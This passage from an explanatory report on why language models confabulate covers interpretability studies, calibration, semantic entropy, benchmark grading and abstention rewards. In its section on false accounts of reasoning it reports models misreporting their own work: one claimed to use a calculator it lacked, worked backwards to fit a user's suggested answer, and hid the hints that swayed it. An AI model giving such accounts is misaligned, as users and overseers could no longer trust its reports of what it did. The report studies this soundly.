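2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen this tendency.
3. If the model has learned about the person, as it has about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known answer" features. These suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features.
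4. Other features can then determine the answer. For Jordan, some lead from his name to basketball, and others lead from the word "sport" to sports in general.

A model can confabulate if a name is familiar enough to trigger step 3 but the network doesn't supply the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to answer. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan.

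The researchers amplified or suppressed the features to test this explanation:

| Question | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Amplify "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes answers with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Amplify "unfamiliar name" | Not enough to make the model decline |
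| A paper by Batson | Declines | Amplify "known answer" | Confabulates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Suppress "known answer" | Declines if the suppression is strong enough |

Most of the results fit the proposed mechanism, but when the researchers amplified the "unfamiliar name" features for Jordan, the model should have declined to answer but didn't. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

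This account gives separate reasons for why the model answers at all and why it gives a particular false answer. Recognising Karpathy's name weakened the model's tendency to decline, and the association between Karpathy and deep learning made a famous deep learning paper a likely guess. It is unclear whether the model had no stored knowledge of Karpathy's real papers or failed to recall it. The false titles for Kalai's dissertation could have arisen in the same way, since a chatbot may well recognise his name without having learned the title.

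### Familiar names in open models

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, whose parameters are public, have similar features. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by

s = (share of known items that activate it) − (share of unknown items that activate it),

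and the reverse for features that respond to unknown items. A feature that responded only to famous players would score well on players and badly on songs, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown items were in the middle layers and responded to small changes in a name. "12 Angry Men" activated the known-item feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-item feature. The unknown-item feature was also more active for titles of songs released after the models' training.

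The researchers then asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown items. It declined to answer almost every question when they amplified the unknown-item feature, and slightly fewer than usual when they amplified the known-item feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

The interventions added a vector with about twice the magnitude of the model's entire activation vector, which is far outside normal operation. In a test that avoids this problem, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-item feature. The model then declined much less often, which is better evidence that it normally uses the feature.

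The feature also affects recall. In a transformer, certain attention units copy facts about a name to the position where the answer will appear. Amplifying the unknown-item feature made these units attend less to the name, even when the item was known. The model might decline to answer because the feature signals that the name is unfamiliar, because it can no longer retrieve the facts, or both.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but changing them also affected the chat model's refusals. Pretraining apparently taught the network to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and post-training linked this distinction to refusing. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments with invented people, teaching models to refuse questions about one attribute hardly affected their responses to questions about the others. These models were small and learned to refuse from narrow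 data, so a general link between unfamiliar names and refusing may require more varied examples.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied false answers. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining.

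They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was producing the answer. If h is the combined output of a layer's neurons and h⁽ʲ⁾ is the part from neuron j, the contribution is

‖h⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖h‖,

the length of the neuron's part divided by the length of the whole. They then trained a linear classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that set most of its weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which contributed more when an answer was false, are the H-Neurons.

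H-Neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons of the type examined. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each have about 459,000 neurons of that type, including about 160 H-Neurons in Mistral and only about nine in Llama. The table compares the percentage accuracy of classifiers on new questions when they use H-Neurons and when they use the same number of random neurons.

| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Invented things |
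|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

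H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison except on Llama-3.1-8B's answers about invented things, where they did worse. However, the questions a model always gets right are probably about better-known subjects than those it always gets wrong, so the neurons may respond to obscure subjects or to hesitation rather than to false answers. The classifier also can't be used to determine why an answer is false, because the errors used to train it could have come from any of the four sources.

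Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, adopt false statements from the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The effect was stronger in smaller models and sometimes reversed at intermediate factors. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is untrue or unsafe.

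This explanation would fit Claude's default tendency to decline to answer, since both concern whether a model gives the user an answer. But the interventions could also have impaired the models in other ways. For example, a model that reads its prompt less accurately would adopt fewer false statements from it and so appear less compliant. None of the four tests measures ordinary factual errors, which the researchers had used to select the neurons. The researchers acknowledge that simply scaling the neurons is not enough to control confabulation while keeping a model helpful.

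To find out when the H-Neurons acquired this role, the researchers applied the classifiers to the base models without retraining them. The classifiers still distinguished true from false answers well above chance in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.86 for both Mistral models on general knowledge. Post-training had also changed the H-Neurons less than it had changed most other neurons. This is good evidence that the difference in activity arises during pretraining, as one would expect if pretraining produces false answers. It doesn't show that these neurons cause the base models' errors.

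### Recall that fails partway

In their 2026 tests, Hu and colleagues found that models often failed to use facts they had stated correctly when asked directly. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traced a similar failure through the layers of an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers asked the model for the same facts in several wordings and selected those it gave correctly in one wording but not in another. For example, it could complete a sentence about the expertise of Isaac Barrow, a seventeenth-century mathematician, but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was unclear.

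The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to rank tokens at every layer. They measured how often the right answer ranked first at each layer and took the highest rate. This peak rate averaged 78% when the model went on to answer correctly and 31% when it failed.

In most failures, the right answer never ranked first. In some, it became about as probable as in a successful recall before later layers suppressed it. The neurons contributed more to this suppression than attention did. A classifier could detect failures with 88% accuracy from how the output token's probability changed across the layers.

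In a sample the researchers sorted by hand, only about half of the wrong outputs were confabulations that named an incorrect person, place or thing. The others were irrelevant or, as with Barrow, expressed uncertainty. A correct answer in one wording may also have been a lucky guess. The logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in the form the output step needs.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for stored answers differently, by training a probe to rank correct answers above incorrect ones using a model's activations. Across three open models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe's rankings than with rankings based on the model's output probabilities. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts.

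Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. In the reversal experiments, models could choose a name from a list when they couldn't supply it themselves. A model can therefore have enough information to recognise a fact but be unable to retrieve it for a given question, so failed recall is a source of error distinct from missing knowledge.

### How networks add

In arithmetic, a simple rule gives every answer, so researchers can compare the network's method with the rule. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other finds only the last digit, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

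This method works as long as the approximate path is off by less than five. If it were off by more, the answer would have the right last digit but be wrong by at least ten.

The model also uses its feature for 6 plus 9 outside explicit sums. In one text, it had to predict the year of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995, and the model used this feature to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums. It could presumably use the same calculation to give a plausible year to a reference that doesn't exist.

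In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four other models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. To find which neurons affected the answer, they ran a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one activation at a time with its value from another problem, such as 21 + 17. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

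Each of these neurons typically responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others when, for example, the first number was even. 226 − 68 fit several of these patterns, and each matching neuron slightly raised the probability of 158. The researchers call this combination of neurons a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

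The researchers tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. They also tested Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero at every stage examined. The heuristics were therefore important from early in training, and there was no sign that they had replaced another method.

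On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from having too few heuristics. But the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. A wrong sum can therefore come from many partial rules that are each reasonable, rather than from one false rule.

The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned a single general method for modular addition, but it was trained on nothing else. Tokenization may also contribute to the difference. Llama 3 represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, which makes it harder to learn a method that works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a separate token for each digit might add differently. The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, so a more unified method could look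 like a collection of separate rules in their analysis.

### False accounts of the model's own reasoning

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed the same two parallel paths as before. The account was partly right, since the network did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. However, it left out the approximate path and included a carrying step that the trace didn't show.

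The researchers explain that the model learns to calculate through one process and to explain calculations through another. Its training text contains many explanations of sums, nearly all of them from people who carry digits. Predicting this text teaches the model how people explain addition, regardless of how its own network adds. The explanation is a pattern in the text, while the underlying structure is the network's computation.

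The model gave a false account of something it had just done itself, which is closer to clinical confabulation than giving a false birthday is. Pantsar and Fabry's objection to the word is therefore weaker here. But nothing suggests that the false account came from a faulty memory of the calculation.

A model can also misreport its reasoning while it is working on an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (In radians, it is about 0.755.)

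Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model wrote different reasoning that supported it. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers chose these problems because they expected such a result, so the examples don't show how common that result is.

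Experimenters can test written reasoning on many more questions by planting a known influence in the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some tests the right option in every worked example was A, and in others the user suggested an answer. When these influences pointed to a wrong answer, the models often followed them. The user's suggestion had the larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The models justified the wrong answers with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the influence.

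Models trained to reason at length before answering do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. An omission is less serious than a false statement, because a model can leave out an influence and still describe other steps correctly. But a reader relying on the explanation would usually not learn why the answer changed.

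Some models can report a little about their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and rarely claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none. The correct answers can't be simple imitation of the training text, because nothing in the prompt indicated which concept Lindsey had added.

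Other kinds of self-report are less reliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-item feature for known ones made "yes" less likely, so the feature influences these answers. But its normal activity was not enough to make the model say that it didn't know an item, although the feature strongly affected whether the model declined to answer.

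## Uncertainty, grading and reward

A model can register that a question is unfamiliar and still not report this when asked, as Gemma 2's answers about unknown players and films illustrate. Researchers have other ways to measure whether a model is guessing. They have also investigated why a model that could abstain answers anyway.

### Ways to measure uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Long answers have low probabilities whatever their content, so researchers often use the average log probability per token instead. Neither measure separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. For example, a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" will appear uncertain about the capital of France.

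Researchers can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100. In a method called P(True), the model reads several of its own answers and judges whether a particular one is true. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence in that answer.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures agreement between repeated answers. It has three steps:

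1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of group k.

The main version of the method calculates pₖ from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group as pₖ, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, and it performed about as well.

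### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a user asks ten times where an obscure person was born, and the model's answers fall into six groups:

| Meaning | Answers | pₖ | −pₖ ln pₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| York | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Hull | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Bath | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Derby | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Truro | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.70. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, so this score strongly suggests guessing.

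Now suppose the user asks which academic society elected Sarita Adve in 2020, and the model names the Association for Computing Machinery all ten times, in ten different wordings. There is only one group, with pₖ = 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. The answer is wrong, but ten correct answers would have had the same score. (Entropy calculated over the exact wordings would have been 2.30, which is no better, because it would also flag ten wordings of a correct answer.)

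Semantic entropy helps distinguish two sources of error among answers already known to be false. Answers that vary in meaning across samples suggest that the model lacked the relevant fact, while a repeated answer suggests that it learned a wrong pattern or copied a falsehood. The method can't make this distinction when an answer's truth is unknown, because a low score is consistent with both a fact and a repeated error. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, treats low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, which is safe only where repeated errors are rare.

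A moderately strong association gives mixed results. In the earlier example of surnames and ten cities, the model gives a stranger's most likely birthplace a probability of 0.91. For about 39% of strangers (0.91¹⁰), all ten answers will name that city, so the semantic entropy will be zero, even though 9% of these people were born elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in other detectors when they planted associations in training data.

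Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, meaning that a false answer scored higher than a true one in about four out of five comparisons. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' activations 0.687. The classifier could in principle detect any kind of error, including repeated ones. Because semantic entropy still did better, the researchers infer that arbitrary errors are a main type of mistake.

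That inference is less certain than the measurements, because the classifier may have done badly for other reasons. To induce more confabulation, the researchers also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions. On Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, semantic entropy did barely better than guessing. The share of arbitrary errors depends heavily on which questions researchers choose.

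The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need another step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they wrote questions that it would answer and measured how far new answers agreed with it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead compares each claim with 25 new responses to the same prompt, and sorts the responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy across these three groups is zero when all 25 responses support the claim, but also when all 25 contradict it.

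Producing ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a linear probe to estimate it from a model's activations, without repeated answers. This worked across several models and tasks, so the activations contain information about whether the answers would vary in meaning. As with the Othello and taxi probes, this doesn't show that the information affects whether the model answers.

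### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives another 400 with 50% confidence and gets 40% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

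OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning. In his talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala blamed such declines on post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. This can't be the direct cause for GPT-4, because the questions didn't offer "I don't know" as an option.

A reward for right answers can cause overconfidence even when the model can't abstain. Suppose A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A calibrated model that samples its answer from these probabilities is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so the reward favours putting all the probability on A. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, would penalise that overconfidence.

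The same pressure could make semantic entropy harder to interpret. A base model that assigns similar probabilities to two names will give both when asked repeatedly. After enough reward training, it might give the same name every time, and its guess would look like a firmly learned error. A repeated false answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model learned a wrong pattern if the model is heavily post-trained than if it is a base model.

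Newer measurements also show overconfidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, cites results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Around mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on it, and none got more than 30% of the answers right. A model with 10% accuracy would need an average confidence above 80% to have an error that large. But the questions were chosen to be hard for leading models, which makes the models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions.

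*CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, reports a calibration error of 0.318 before its training method was applied. More confident answers tended to be more accurate, but the models were generally overconfident, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure confabulation. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never confabulates but has a calibration error of 100%.

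### Why a guess beats abstaining

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these scores favour guessing. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

The proof assumes a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is right. Whatever the test-taker believes, the answers' probabilities of being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that answer earns more than zero points on average, while abstaining always earns zero. For example, guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

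"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common it is for grading to give no credit for abstaining. Nine of them, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, gave none. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a confabulation. Several of the ten benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a wrong answer, which rewards bluffing even more.

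The survey is small, dates from mid-2025, and covers few questions of the kind that produce false birthdays or dissertation titles. It supports the claim that developers could gain little on the main leaderboards by teaching models to abstain, but it doesn't measure how much confabulation this lack of incentive causes. Leaderboards can affect models only through developers' choices, such as which training methods to keep and which version to release.

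### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose that every question should come with a confidence target, t. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

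which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the middle target, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. The proposal's new element is to state the penalty in the prompt, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Without that statement, which model scores best depends on the size of the penalty, because a heavier penalty favors models that abstain more often. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

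OpenAI's results on SimpleQA illustrate how much the penalty matters. In a summary of their work on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. These results give the following scores per 100 questions:

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
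|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher, but any penalty above about 0.04 points puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. A model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both of them at each of the three higher targets, because even GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

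The comparison also weakens the argument that grading explains why confabulation persists. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of these questions, even though abstaining kept it from ranking first on accuracy. Leaderboards may discourage abstention, but they evidently don't prevent a developer from training a model to abstain.

### Whether abstentions fall on the right questions

The scores in the table assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with and without an instruction to make a best guess if unsure:

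| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when both models were told to guess. The change in its answers is also some of the clearest evidence that a model can detect when it is guessing. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Without the instruction, it had been right on 43% of the questions it answered, so its abstentions were far from random.

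In a second experiment, in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a penalty of 1 improved all four models' scores under that penalty. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

The models adjusted to the penalty in the right direction, but they remained overconfident and didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model's average score was negative, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the prompt had set 75% as the threshold.

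*I-CALM* (2026) studies a similar approach for models already in use. The prompt states the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so the approach doesn't require retraining or access to the model's internals.

### Rewarding calibration and abstention

A developer can also penalize errors during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty called the Brier score. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

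If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model gains by reporting its confidence accurately. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on both the training task and other questions.

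A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate confidence, but it can favor deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model would therefore do better to give an answer it is sure is false, and this holds for every p between 0 and about 0.65. The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

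*TruthRL* (2025) rewards abstention instead of stated confidence. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average, while the abstentions and wrong answers are 0.125 below it, so a single lucky guess makes the model less likely to abstain. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average is then −0.5, which puts the abstentions 0.5 above it and the wrong answers 0.5 below it.

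If all eight responses are wrong answers or abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. TruthRL's reward still scores the abstentions higher than the wrong answers. Right-or-wrong rewards explain more directly than leaderboards why post-trained models guess, because training uses the rewards to update the model's parameters. This explanation applies only where developers use such rewards on questions that the model often can't answer.

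During TruthRL's training, abstention rose steadily for one group of questions and fell for another, which suggests that the model learned to distinguish between them rather than abstaining more overall. But its rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that any fixed penalty λ for wrong answers sets such a threshold, at λ/(1 + λ). A hospital and a quiz team that wanted different thresholds would therefore need different models. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

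The 2026 study instead trains one model to follow explicit confidence targets, which Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. It reports that users can control the target finely, that the model's general abilities remain largely intact, and that its calibration is competitive with other methods. These results are encouraging, but good calibration on test questions doesn't guarantee the same on the questions users ask.

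### The cost in answers withheld

A model that abstains more will also withhold some right answers. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss in their four large models by having each one answer every SimpleQA question twice and judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives percentages of all questions. The error rates are calculated from the published scores for penalties of 0 and 1.

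| Model | Right: before / after check | Wrong: before / after check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 28 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 44 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 47 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. The check is worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. However, on a benchmark that counts only right answers, the check lowers every model's score, which supports the argument about grading.

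About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok remained after the check. About two-thirds remained for Claude, which had abstained on a third of the questions before the check. Some will have remained by chance, since a model that gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time will give it both times in 36% of pairs. Others are probably errors the model would repeat many times.

*CalibraRL* looks for needless abstentions by checking how often a model's answers are right on questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes says "I don't know". If the answers are usually right, the abstentions were probably unnecessary. The paper therefore proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how well the model answers that particular question.

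### Objections to rewarding abstention

Users may prefer an uncertain answer to none. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a suggestion in seconds, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is useful to them. Someone asking how many people a lift can carry needs much more certainty. Kalai and colleagues accept that how much harm an error does depends on the situation, and that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Even a model that handles stated confidence levels well would have to infer the right level in most conversations, and their tests don't measure that ability.

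Forcing a model to either answer or abstain also discards information. If a model has good evidence that someone's birthday is in the autumn, "sometime in autumn" is a better reply than either "30 September" or "I don't know". Benchmarks that score only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions give no specific credit for it. An apparent abstention can also be a false statement. The grading instructions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* distinguish abstaining from claiming that a question can't be answered, which is wrong whenever an answer exists.

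A more basic limitation is that a model abstains only when it gives its answer a low probability. In the earlier surname example, a model gives a 91% probability to a birthplace that is right for only 37% of emigrants' children. With a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model's probability implies an average score of 0.91 − 0.09 × 3 = 0.64 points per answer. The actual average is 0.37 − 0.63 × 3 = −1.52. Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't help, because 91% is well above the 75% target.

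Training with penalties could lower that estimate if the training data included enough emigrants' children and the questions contained something that identified them as such. The model would then have learned where its rule fails and could abstain, but it still would not have learned where any of these people were born.

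## Error rates and cases from models in use

Published hallucination rates for models released since late 2025 range from under 1% to 94%. Much of this spread comes from how hard the questions are and what the testers count as an error, though the models also differ.

### Short questions answered from memory

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company defines a model's hallucination rate as

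wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This fraction excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

As of early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis calculates this score by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

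Carbon's two figures give a rough breakdown of its answers. If c is its share of right answers, its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − c), and the difference between them is 0.54. Carbon therefore answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37% or so.

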